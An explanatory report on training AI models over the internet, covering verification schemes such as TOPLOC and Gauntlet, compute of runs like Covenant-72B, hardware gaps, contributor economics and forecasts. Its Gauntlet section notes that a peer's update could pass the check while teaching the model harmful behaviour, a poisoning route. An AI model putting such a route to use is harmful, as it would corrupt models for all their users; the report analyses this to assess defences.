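A contributor who wants credit for less work could run a smaller model, cut answers short or choose only easy problems. Jaghouar and colleagues designed a check for each.

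The main check is a method called TOPLOC. While a contributor's machine generates an answer, it records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens, which slows generation by about 1%. A trusted machine then runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the values. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the answer, because the text already exists. The trusted machine can also check only a random sample of answers, since contributors don't know which ones it will pick. The comparison allows for small differences between types of GPU but detects when a contributor has used a different or less precise model.

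A cheat could still write the answer with a small model and then run it through the large one to get the right fingerprints. But the large model would have given some of those words a very low probability, and validators look for this. They also check that an answer ends where the model could plausibly have ended it. To stop contributors from choosing easy problems, a fixed formula assigns problems to each machine, and validators can repeat the calculation.

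Training over the internet has no test for gradients that takes as little computation. The obvious way to check a gradient is to repeat the calculation that produced it. Pluralis instead checks that a machine is running unmodified software before letting it join, which Snewin calls a weak form of verification.

### What INTELLECT-2 leaves to the data centre

INTELLECT-2 began with QwQ-32B, a finished reasoning model, and Jaghouar and colleagues report that their training improved it. The contributors' machines did most of the work in this last stage of the model's development but none of the pretraining. Central machines updated the model, and a larger model would need more central computing capacity.

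Memory becomes a problem again for larger models, even if contributors only generate text. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would fill the memory of 28 gaming cards. Contributors can each hold part of such a model and run it as a pipeline, as in SYNTHETIC-2, a later Prime Intellect project that generated training data on scattered machines.

INTELLECT-3 was a larger run that also used reinforcement learning with slightly old copies of the model, but Prime Intellect trained it centrally. Epoch AI thinks its success is a step towards larger runs over the internet. The run showed that the training method works at a larger scale, but it didn't test whether a network of outside contributors could supply the computing power. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI still listed INTELLECT-2 as the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run.

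## How large have training runs over the internet been?

The largest pretraining run over the internet with a known amount of compute is Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI presented in March 2026. It took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, one and a half times the estimate for GPT-3, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Grok 4, the largest frontier run with a published estimate, took about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

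The table calculates compute for the main pretraining runs as 6 × parameters × tokens. The last column shows how many times more compute Grok 4 used, and a dash marks a figure not covered here. The inputs come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) and, for Pluralis's own runs, from Pluralis.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Peers and hardware | Grok 4 took |
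|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run of 2020 | 2020 | – | – | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ (implied) | – | over 500 million × |
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14, with 8 H100s each | 8,300× |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – | 1,700× |
| Node0-7.5B (Pluralis) | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | – | 300,000× |
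| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | March 2026 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | up to 20 at a time, with at least 8 B200s each | 1,000× |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis) | May to June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | about 60 contributors at a time, over half with gaming cards, plus Pluralis's own machines | 19,000× |
| Pluralis-13B (Pluralis) | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | – | 100,000× |

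Epoch AI found that the compute of decentralised projects grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, by which time the largest runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing by 600,000 gives an indirect estimate for 2020 of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in under an hour.

For Pluralis-8B, the formula gives less than the 3.1 × 10²² FLOP mentioned earlier, mostly because it omits some of the computation in attention. Pluralis's website also lists a slightly higher token count for this run, 531.8 billion, which would raise the formula's result to 2.7 × 10²² FLOP. Both differences are negligible compared with a 19,000-fold gap.

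The table leaves out INTELLECT-2 and Hermes 4.3, which began with models that other developers had pretrained. It also leaves out an earlier 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis, which Epoch AI counts among the largest runs of 2025 without giving a separate compute figure.

### How Covenant-72B worked

Only approved participants could join INTELLECT-1 and Consilience. Covenant AI wanted to show that strangers could pretrain a large model together, so it let anyone with suitable hardware join its run.

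Each peer needed a server with at least eight B200s, an NVIDIA data-centre chip more than twice as fast as the H100. Each peer held a complete copy of the model. With 32-bit numbers, the parameters, AdamW's two values for each parameter and SparseLoCo's store of unsent changes would take up 1.16 terabytes. Eight B200s have only about 1.4 terabytes of memory, which must also hold gradients and intermediate results. Peers therefore kept the unsent changes in main memory during training, and swapped them with AdamW's values when preparing an update.

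Each peer did 30 training steps in a 20-minute round. The peers then exchanged their updates, which SparseLoCo had compressed by a factor of 146. Each peer processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, so a round with 17 peers covered about 200 million tokens.

At most 20 peers could contribute to each round of Covenant-72B's training, and the average was 16.9. Twenty peers with eight B200s each have 160 chips, equivalent to somewhat under 400 H100s. xAI had up to 200,000 chips for Grok 4. Most of the gap in compute comes from the small number of chips rather than the length of the run. Covenant-72B's 6,190 rounds would have taken 91 days even without interruptions, longer than Meta needed to train Llama 3.1 405B.

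Covenant AI adjusted the training schedule twice. Because participation was low, the model needed more steps to reach its target of 1.1 trillion tokens, so around step 80,000 the team stopped reducing the size of the inner updates for 13,500 steps. Around step 110,000, the loss and several other measures stopped improving. The team then lowered the outer update's multiplier, *α*, from 1 to 0.65, which helped.

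Lidin and colleagues report a "compute utilization" of 94.5%, but this is the share of time that peers spent computing. Utilisation usually means the share of the chips' peak rate that a run achieves. In a 20-minute window, a peer processed 11.8 million tokens, which by the usual formula took 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 540 trillion FLOP/s for each of its eight chips. A B200's 16-bit peak is about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, so utilisation was about 24%, compared with 38 to 43% in Meta's run.

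In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the "effective throughput" of Templar, Covenant AI's training network, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But the run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP over 91 days, an average of 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is one-fifteenth of Epoch AI's figure. That figure is close to the theoretical 8-bit peak of all the chips in the network, so it probably describes the chips' maximum speed rather than the speed of the training.

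### Gauntlet: scoring and paying strangers

An open run has to deal with peers that are broken, lazy or hostile. Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet, which ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own currency, TAO. Bittensor is divided into subnets that each reward participants for a particular kind of work, and Covenant-72B ran on Subnet 3. Gauntlet worked like this:

1. Each peer trained on text assigned to it and uploaded its compressed update to online storage, where the others could read it.
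2. A validator ran quick checks on every peer, for example whether it was online and whether its copy of the model was current.
3. For some of the peers, the validator measured the model's loss on a small amount of text before and after applying the peer's update. The more the loss fell, the better the score.
4. The validator made the same measurement on text that it had not assigned to that peer. If the update helped more on this other text than on the assigned text, the peer got a negative score.
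5. A rating system designed for multiplayer games combined the results of many rounds, because a single small test is noisy.
6. The validator selected the updates with the best scores, and all peers downloaded and averaged them.

The fourth step tests for copying. A model improves most on the text it has just trained on, so an honest update should help most on the peer's own text. A copied update has no such advantage, because it came from training on different text.

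Gauntlet takes less compute than repeating a peer's training because it needs only forward passes on small samples. However, it checks only whether an update helps, so it can't confirm that the peer calculated the update correctly. An attacker's update would probably pass if it lowered the average loss while also teaching the model some harmful behaviour. Gauntlet also rescaled each update relative to the median update size, so that no single peer could dominate the average.

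The spare capacity that made the run robust also wasted a lot of work. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and the validator used the updates from 16.9 of them. Some of the others failed the checks, but Covenant AI also attracted more peers than it needed so that it could replace any that dropped out. If the unused peers trained as much as the rest, the network performed about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a third of which contributed nothing to the model.

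The run also relied on central infrastructure. All the updates passed through storage at Cloudflare, a large internet company, and the training text came from online storage.

### Did the exchange really take 70 seconds?

Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round with 20 peers, on connections of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At their compression settings of 896 bits per 4,096 parameters, an update for 72.7 billion parameters would be 15.9 gigabits, or about 2 gigabytes.

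| Task | Data per round | Time at the stated speed |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading one update | 15.9 gigabits | 145 seconds |
| Downloading 19 updates | 302 gigabits | 605 seconds |

The upload alone would take twice as long as the whole reported exchange, and the two transfers together would take 12.5 minutes. If peers had to stop training during the transfers, they would have spent 62% of the run computing instead of 94.5%. A more compact code for the positions of the values would shrink the update by at most a third. Lidin and colleagues avoided such a code because it took too long to run.

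The paper's figures for a smaller SparseLoCo run have the same problem. With 8 billion parameters and 15 peers, the transfers should take about 65 seconds at the same speeds, but the reported time is 12 seconds.

Possible explanations are that the speeds are in megabytes per second, not megabits, or that they apply to each of a peer's eight chips separately. Either would make the connections eight times faster, so the transfers for Covenant-72B would take about 94 seconds with 20 peers, or 81 with the average number. Peers that finished their 30 steps early could also have started uploading before the 20 minutes were over. None of this is confirmed, so the 70-second figure is good evidence only for peers with connections of several gigabits per second, which are common in data centres but rare in homes.

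This also affects the comparison with INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues report that its copies trained for 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and then exchanged updates for 8.3 minutes on average (Epoch AI gives 7 minutes). They present Covenant-72B's much shorter exchange as progress, since the model was seven times larger and synchronised after 30 steps instead of 100.

Better compression can explain only part of the difference. INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 8-bit values, so each update was 80 gigabits. In an all-reduce among 14 nodes, each node would send and receive about 149 gigabits, which takes 8.3 minutes at 300 megabits per second. SparseLoCo's advantage is mostly in uploading. A Covenant-72B peer uploaded about a ninth as much as an INTELLECT-1 node but downloaded twice as much, because it had to fetch every other peer's update. To finish in 70 seconds, it must have had a far faster download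 connection than the average INTELLECT-1 node.

### How good is the model?

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in data centres, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and K2 from the open research project LLM360. They also tested the two earlier internet-trained models. The scores are percentages of correct answers on multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and, for MMLU, academic and professional knowledge.

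| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B | Consilience 40B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ | 2.9 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 31.1 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 55.8 | 71.8 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 76.1 | 77.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 35.2 | 43.8 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 63.7 | 70.3 |
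| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 57.0 | 63.3 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 24.2 | 32.7 |

Covenant-72B scored higher than K2 on three of the seven tests and higher than LLaMA-2-70B on two, despite being trained with less compute than either. This is a respectable result and a large improvement on earlier internet-trained models. It does not show how much the training method reduced quality because, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, the models also differ in their training text, tokenisers and training recipes.

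The choice of training text can make a large difference to the MMLU score. Covenant AI trained the model on ordinary web text until nearly the end, then on 14 billion tokens of selected material, including instructions, code and mathematics. This last phase used just over 1% of the tokens but raised the score from 62.5 to 67.1. Before this phase, Covenant-72B scored below both data-centre models. Its web text also came from a collection published in 2024, a year after LLaMA 2. Better text could have made up for losses from rare synchronisation and heavy compression, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

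The data-centre models also don't represent the frontier of 2026 well. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it might be "a bit old fashioned in 2026" (Clark, in *ImportAI 449*). Qwen3-8B has about a ninth as many parameters as Covenant-72B but took 3.5 times as much compute to train.

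Covenant AI also trained a chat version of the model on another 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and worked examples, separately from the network. K2's chat version did better than Covenant's on 9 of 13 tests, including school-level mathematics problems (79.0 against 63.9), but Covenant's was much better at following precise instructions (64.7 against 45.5).

Compute alone is not a reliable guide to how well these models perform. Consilience took almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests, and its MMLU score is no better than guessing among four answers. Nous Research trained it with DeMo, but DeMo may not have caused the low scores, since the two models were trained on different text. In addition, a competitor ran the tests and had to use different software for Consilience because the standard package didn't support its design.

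### What happened to the network

Later in 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a network he claimed he no longer ran. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, Dare said Steeves had stopped payments to Covenant's subnets, removed the team's control of its community channels and sold tokens to pressure it. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed these accusations. TAO lost 15 to 18% of its value.

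Whoever was right, the dispute showed that gathering chips this way has a weakness. Peers received their rewards through Bittensor, so a conflict over its management could break up a network whose training method still worked. Covenant AI said it would continue its work elsewhere. Pylon's operator says in OpenAgents' *OAPN #3* that some people connected to Templar have since moved to Pylon, a rival network.

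A developer known as Const rebuilt Subnet 3 as Teutonic within four days of Covenant's departure and announced plans for a trillion-parameter model, according to *Teutonic is live* from TAO Daily, a site that covers Bittensor. Training such a model on 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 250 times as much as Covenant-72B.

Teutonic's first model is much smaller, and its participants did not train it together. The model's web page, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, describes a competition in which participants separately train improved versions of the current best model. A new version replaces it only if tests show with statistical confidence that it predicts text better. This needs very little communication, but the participants' computing power doesn't add up as it does in a joint run. If 20 of them spend a day on rival versions and one wins, the model gains only one participant's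 work. Each winner can build on earlier ones, but each improvement has to come from a single participant's hardware.

None of the later runs in the table comes close to Covenant-72B. Pluralis-8B, the largest of them, took about one-nineteenth of its compute.

### The claim for a larger model: DiLoCoX-107B

In a March 2026 press release, 0G Labs (2026), which operates a blockchain for AI, said that it had trained a model larger than Covenant-72B in July 2025, before Covenant AI set its record. The model, DiLoCoX-107B, has 107 billion parameters, 48% more than Covenant-72B. 0G Labs developed the training method with China Mobile, the Chinese telephone company.

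The number of parameters is only half of the calculation, and 0G Labs does not say how much text it used. The possibilities span an enormous range:

| Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 6.4 × 10²¹ | 1/75 |
| 750 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | equal |
| 2.1 trillion (20 per parameter) | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 times as much |

A short test of a new method needs only enough text to show that the loss falls as expected. The figures 0G Labs gives are all about communication. DiLoCoX splits the model by layer, compresses the updates and lets training continue while they are in transit. 0G Labs says this made communication 357 times more efficient than an ordinary all-reduce. That saving may be impressive, but it doesn't indicate how large the run was, because it would be the same whether training lasted an hour or three months.

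The network is just as unclear. The press release mentions "ordinary 1 Gbps internet connections" and calls this consumer bandwidth, although it is about 16 times a typical home upload speed. It doesn't say where the machines were or who owned them. A run on machines in a single building, with links capped at 1 Gbps, would show that the method works with little bandwidth, but it would not be a run over the internet like INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B. 0G Labs also calls the research peer-reviewed, but the only place of publication it names is a preprint server, which does not review papers.

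DiLoCoX-107B therefore has no row in the table of runs. In the same announcement, 0G Labs said it had begun to train the model again in public and would release the weights, intermediate versions and details of the training text. Those releases would establish the size of the new run, but not of the first.

### Who takes part?

The best-known runs have relied on data-centre chips. Participants in INTELLECT-1 had servers with eight H100s, and those in Covenant-72B had servers with at least eight B200s. Nous Research's Consilience probably needed servers too, because its 40 billion parameters and the momentum that DeMo stores take up 320 gigabytes at 32 bits, which exceeds the combined memory of 13 gaming cards.

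New peers could join the Covenant-72B training run without anyone's approval. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants over the whole run, based on Bittensor identities. They consider this a minimum because an identity can change owners. But one owner could also have held several identities, so there may have been fewer than 70 separate people or companies.

Pluralis is the exception, since it designed its system for machines that can hold only part of a model. It describes its participants as a mixture of gaming cards in homes, machines rented from large cloud companies and small operators who offer chips on online marketplaces. Its three runs make up less than 4% of the compute in the table, and Pluralis itself supplied much of that. Outsiders did an estimated 35% of the useful work in Pluralis-8B. If that is right, they contributed less than 2% of the compute in the table,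 even if they did all the useful work in the other two runs. Home users can have supplied only part of this, because some outsiders used rented or data-centre machines.

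## Could projects on the internet gather enough chips?

Epoch AI is optimistic that the training methods would work on far more chips than projects on the internet have gathered so far, but it is doubtful that the projects can gather that many.

It is optimistic because earlier runs left some savings unused. INTELLECT-1 synchronised every 100 steps and sent 8-bit values. Sending only a quarter of the values, at 4 bits each, would have cut each message to an eighth of its size and allowed a model eight times as large. That model would also have needed eight times as much text, so the run could have used 64 times as much compute. Continuing to train while messages were being sent could double the model's size again and quadruple the compute. Together, these changes would raise the run's compute from 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, or about 1/30 of Grok 4's. A run of Grok 4's size would need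 further savings, such as SparseLoCo's stronger compression.

### How large is the gap in hardware?

The largest active network that Epoch AI found in December 2025 was Templar, with 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Epoch AI put Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about 300 times as much. That ratio understates the gap, because the figure for Fairwater is based on 30% utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic, while Templar's is close to a peak rate. Fairwater was 5,000 times as fast as Templar's average speed while training Covenant-72B.

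| | Internet network (FLOP/s) | Leading data centre (FLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, as published | 9 × 10¹⁷ (Templar, near peak) | 3 × 10²⁰ (Fairwater Atlanta) | 300 |
| The same, at Templar's training speed | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10²⁰ | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 9 × 10¹⁵ (Pluralis-8B) | 7 to 9 × 10²⁰ (Colossus 2) | 70,000 to 100,000 |

The last row also assumes 30% utilisation for Colossus 2. Epoch AI projected 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the site for July 2026, but its dashboard gives 1.5 million. Covenant AI left Bittensor, and no later run with published figures has been as fast. Pluralis-8B is a poor guide to how many people would take part, though, because Pluralis limited the number of contributors.

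Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A network would have to grow just as fast to keep the gap from widening.

### The Folding@home yardstick

Epoch AI judged how large such networks could become by comparing them with three existing pools of hardware. The first is Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. It reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s during the Covid pandemic. A network running at that speed for 100 days would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4.

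This assumes that every operation goes into training. If the published speed is a peak rate and utilisation is 24%, as in Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, the total falls to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1/100 of Grok 4's training compute. Long, whose company trains models over the internet, calls the published speed a temporary peak and gives a lower figure of 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

The machines were also weak. *GPT@home*, an essay by Gensyn, which builds networks for decentralised training, gives their number as 2 million. That works out to an average of 1.2 trillion FLOP/s per device, about 1/800 of an H100's 16-bit peak. Some could probably do 16-bit arithmetic faster than this, since Long describes the project's capacity as full-precision. But many would have too little memory for even one layer of a large model.

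Gensyn adds that volunteers paid for their own electricity and hardware, which limits how large a project can grow without paying contributors. It looks to cryptocurrencies for a way to attract more of them.

### The Bitcoin yardstick

Bitcoin pays people, known as miners, to run machines that compete to solve a numerical puzzle by guessing. Epoch AI estimated the value of these machines and their buildings from one mining company's accounts, which put the cost at $30 million for every 10¹⁸ guesses per second. The whole network made about 943 times that many guesses, so building it would cost about $28 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to $30 billion.

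None of this mining equipment could train a model, because mining involves no floating-point arithmetic, so the comparison is about money. Epoch AI says $30 billion would pay for a data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The cost of a real site supports this. According to Epoch AI, the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, cost $35 billion and has about 700,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, $30 billion would buy about 600,000 of them. They would perform 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 30% of their 8-bit peak. At 24% of their 16-bit peak, which is closer to what runs over the internet have achieved, they would perform 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time, still more than twice Grok 4's compute.

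It is doubtful whether an AI project could attract this much investment. Bitcoin pays miners automatically, in a currency they can sell at once, and checking a solution takes almost no work. A training project has to judge whether each update helped, and nobody knows what the model will be worth until it is finished. Long replies that a network can start with small, specialised models that are useful in their own right and grow from there.

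Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, is a closer comparison because its miners used GPUs. Gensyn reports that they had several million GPUs and consumed 70 terawatt-hours a year at the peak. That is an average of 8 gigawatts, or 1,600 watts per card if there were 5 million cards. A gaming card draws several times less, so the two figures are hard to reconcile. Either way, Ethereum's payments attracted far more GPUs than any AI project has. But each card worked on its own, and Ethereum stopped using miners in 2022.

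Epoch AI concludes from these two yardsticks that networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. Those multiples imply a starting speed of about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, close to Covenant-72B's actual training speed. Epoch AI's figure for Templar is 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and a network starting at that speed would need to grow less than threefold to match Folding@home.

### The world's stock of AI chips

The third yardstick is the total supply of AI chips. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later estimated that chip companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes.

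The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expects similar growth in 2026. At that rate, there would be roughly 45 million H100-equivalents by October 2026, with about 35 million of them running. Training a model with Grok 4's compute in 100 days at 24% utilisation would take about 240,000 H100s, less than 1% of those running.

Gathering enough chips is difficult because other people own them and are using them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If that share still holds, everyone else, including companies such as xAI that train frontier models themselves, has about 10 million of the running H100-equivalents.

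Nobody has measured how much of the stock is idle. Epoch AI reports that AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. That suggests that at most 20 to 40% of chips are idle, and some of those are unusable because they are under repair or free only briefly between jobs. The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which also suggests that few chips are spare.

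These totals leave out the gaming cards in people's homes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only chips designed for AI.

### How many gaming cards equal 100,000 H100s?

NVIDIA rates its RTX 4090 gaming card at about 165 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit sums, one-sixth of the H100's 989 trillion. 600,000 of these cards would have the same combined peak speed as 100,000 H100s.

Utilisation doubles that number. In the stages of Pluralis-8B that contributors worked on, it was about 20%, compared with 40% in a data centre:

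**cards needed = (100,000 × 989 × 0.40) / (165 × 0.20) ≈ 1.2 million**

Faster machines would reduce the number needed. Pluralis-8B's contributors averaged an estimated 290 trillion FLOP/s each, and about 680,000 such machines would be enough. But if each machine were available only half the time, the project would need twice as many. It would lose still more computing time if machines took seven hours to rejoin, as they did in Pluralis-8B.

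Folding@home gathered two million devices, though they were much slower than RTX 4090s. Two million RTX 4090s could in principle perform Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 90 days. Pluralis attracted 612 applicants for Pluralis-8B, about 1/2,000 of the 1.2 million needed to replace 100,000 H100s.

Using so many cards would also strain the training method. If 80 cards held one copy of the model, 1.2 million cards would hold 15,000 copies, over 100 times as many as any experiment on model quality has used.

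### What does a contributor earn?

Some contributors take part for free, out of interest or because they want an open model to exist. Others expect a reward, usually in a project's own currency. Gensyn says projects can pay early contributors especially well and reduce the rewards once the network is large enough, but warns that this can attract more hardware than anyone has a use for. Contributors' pay also loses value if the currency falls, as happened to participants in Covenant-72B, who were paid in TAO.

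A contributor with data-centre chips can rent them out instead. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its supply grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If its average supply was the midpoint of that range, it paid about $1.70 per H100-hour. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, or about $2 per H100-hour.

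At $2 per H100-hour, a server with eight B200s, the minimum needed to take part in the Covenant-72B run, could be rented out for about $870 a day. The peers that submitted updates to that run supplied roughly a million H100-hours in total, which would have cost about $2 million to rent. A run a thousand times as large, with the same efficiency, would need $2 billion worth of chip time, four times the estimated cost of Grok 4.

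The economics are different for someone who already owns a gaming card. If a project paid as much per useful operation as an H100 customer does, an RTX 4090 would earn about 17 cents an hour, or $4 a day, because at 20% utilisation it does one-twelfth as much work as an H100 at 40%. At its full 450 watts, the card uses 10.8 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs about $1.60 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner would make about $2.40 a day, before accounting for wear on the card.

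Decentralised training loses half the card's speed to the network, but a customer who can use the card on its own, for example to run a small model, avoids that loss. If that customer pays the same price for peak speed as H100 customers do, the card earns $8 a day. A decentralised project can compete for the card only if it pays more for each useful operation than it would in a data centre, or if the owner values something besides money.

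Some projects offer contributors a share in the result. Gensyn suggests that people could own part of the models they help to create. A share is worth little unless the model earns money, which is difficult if anyone can download it for free. Pluralis's design avoids this problem by never giving contributors the whole model, but they then depend on the company to run it and pay them.

### Why frontier companies build their own

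Epoch AI expects frontier companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centres. After a run, a company can also use its data centre's chips to serve customers. Methods in which each peer holds a complete copy of the model would require the company to give strangers the model's parameters, its most valuable secret.

A company that runs short of chips can rent them from another company more easily than it can recruit many chip owners over the internet. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent the year before. An internet project that needs data-centre chips has to compete with these companies for them.

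Google and Meta study decentralised training, but Epoch AI notes that one of their main reasons is to reuse older hardware and cope with failures.

### The case for scattered hardware

Brukhman (2026) argues in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* that a network has a cost advantage because contributors have already paid for their devices. He heads CoinFund, an investment firm with stakes in decentralised AI companies. The argument holds for cards that would otherwise be idle, as the $2.40 a day shows, but not for hardware that people would have to buy.

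Long also argues that small machines can run on cheap, scattered power sources, such as landfill gas or surplus renewable energy, and avoid the cost of cooling, which he puts at about 40% of a data centre's operating expenses. However, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that a facility draws only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much power as its computing equipment. On that assumption, removing all the overhead, including cooling, would save 17 to 29% of the electricity.

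Gaming cards lose far more than that through lower efficiency. At 20% utilisation and full power, RTX 4090s would need about 1,900 gigawatt-hours to match Grok 4's compute, six times Epoch AI's estimate for the real run. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $280 million, more than half the estimated cost of the entire Grok 4 run. Long concedes that small machines may do less work per watt, but he thinks that price matters less than the quality of the model, and that a network could gather more computing power than any company.

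He bases that last claim on Bitcoin, which used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022. When he wrote in 2024, this was roughly 70 times the power of the 350,000 H100s Meta planned to buy. It is now only about 16 times the capacity of New Carlisle. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts across all its data centres at the end of 2025 and forecasts more than 10 in 2027.

Local opposition to large data centres may give supporters of decentralised training a stronger argument. Observer's *The Fight Over Data Centers* (2026) reports that at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same period. Smaller sites put less strain on local power and water, so spreading the chips out could be worth the extra cost. But a large company can also spread its chips over many sites while keeping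 control of them all.

Other supporters don't base their case on size. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), from the Decentralization Research Center, maps such projects using 36 interviews with people who build or study them. It finds that frontier-scale training remains concentrated, but that the alternatives don't depend on matching that scale.

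## When might training over the internet reach frontier compute?

The answer depends on the size of the gap and on how much faster internet runs grow than frontier runs. If both grow at steady rates, the time to catch up is:

**years = ln(gap) / ln(growth of internet runs / growth of frontier runs)**

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute was growing about 20-fold a year for internet training runs and fivefold a year for frontier runs. At those rates, the gap between them would shrink by a factor of 4 each year. A 1,000-fold gap would close in ln(1,000) / ln(4), or 5.0 years, around the end of 2030.

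Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, which implies a gap of about 2,000-fold. It may have used a more exact figure than the 1,000 it quotes. Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much compute as Consilience 40B, the largest internet run Epoch AI names, and a gap of that size would take 5.4 years to close.

The growth rates matter much more than the exact gap. Doubling the gap would add only half a year, but if internet runs grew tenfold a year instead of twentyfold, catching up would take twice as long.

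The formula compares raw compute and ignores any loss of quality. Epoch AI's naive extrapolation suggests that a run split among thousands of copies would need six times as much compute for the same result. If so, matching the frontier in quality would take another 1.3 years.

### Where the 20-fold rate comes from

Epoch AI bases its growth rate on the 600,000-fold rise in the compute of decentralised projects since 2020. That is 20-fold a year if the rise took 4.4 years, or 14-fold a year if it took a full five. At the slower rate, a 1,000-fold gap would take 6.6 years to close.

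The rise also started from a very low base. The largest decentralised run of 2020 used 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, while a single H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 10²¹ FLOP in a month. The first 1,000- to 10,000-fold of the growth therefore required no more compute than one modern chip can supply in a month, and it accounts for more than half of the whole rise on a logarithmic scale.

Further growth needs far more hardware. The peers whose updates went into Covenant-72B together had somewhat under 400 H100-equivalents at any one time. A run with 20 times the compute would need about 8,000 for the same three months, and another 20-fold increase would need about 160,000.

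Growth already looks slower when measured from the first large runs. INTELLECT-1 used 6 × 10²² FLOP in 2024, and Covenant-72B used eight times as much by March 2026. Even if INTELLECT-1 had finished on the last day of 2024, compute would have grown less than sixfold a year, hardly faster than at the frontier.

### Has the trend held since December 2025?

Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet in 2025 used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If compute grew 20-fold a year from there, it would reach 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by early October 2026 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ by the end of the year. The largest run with a known total is still Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the October figure.

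Covenant-72B isn't really new evidence of growth either. According to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, the run started on 12 September, more than three months before Epoch AI published its forecast. Pluralis-8B, at about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, is the largest run with a known compute total that began after the forecast.

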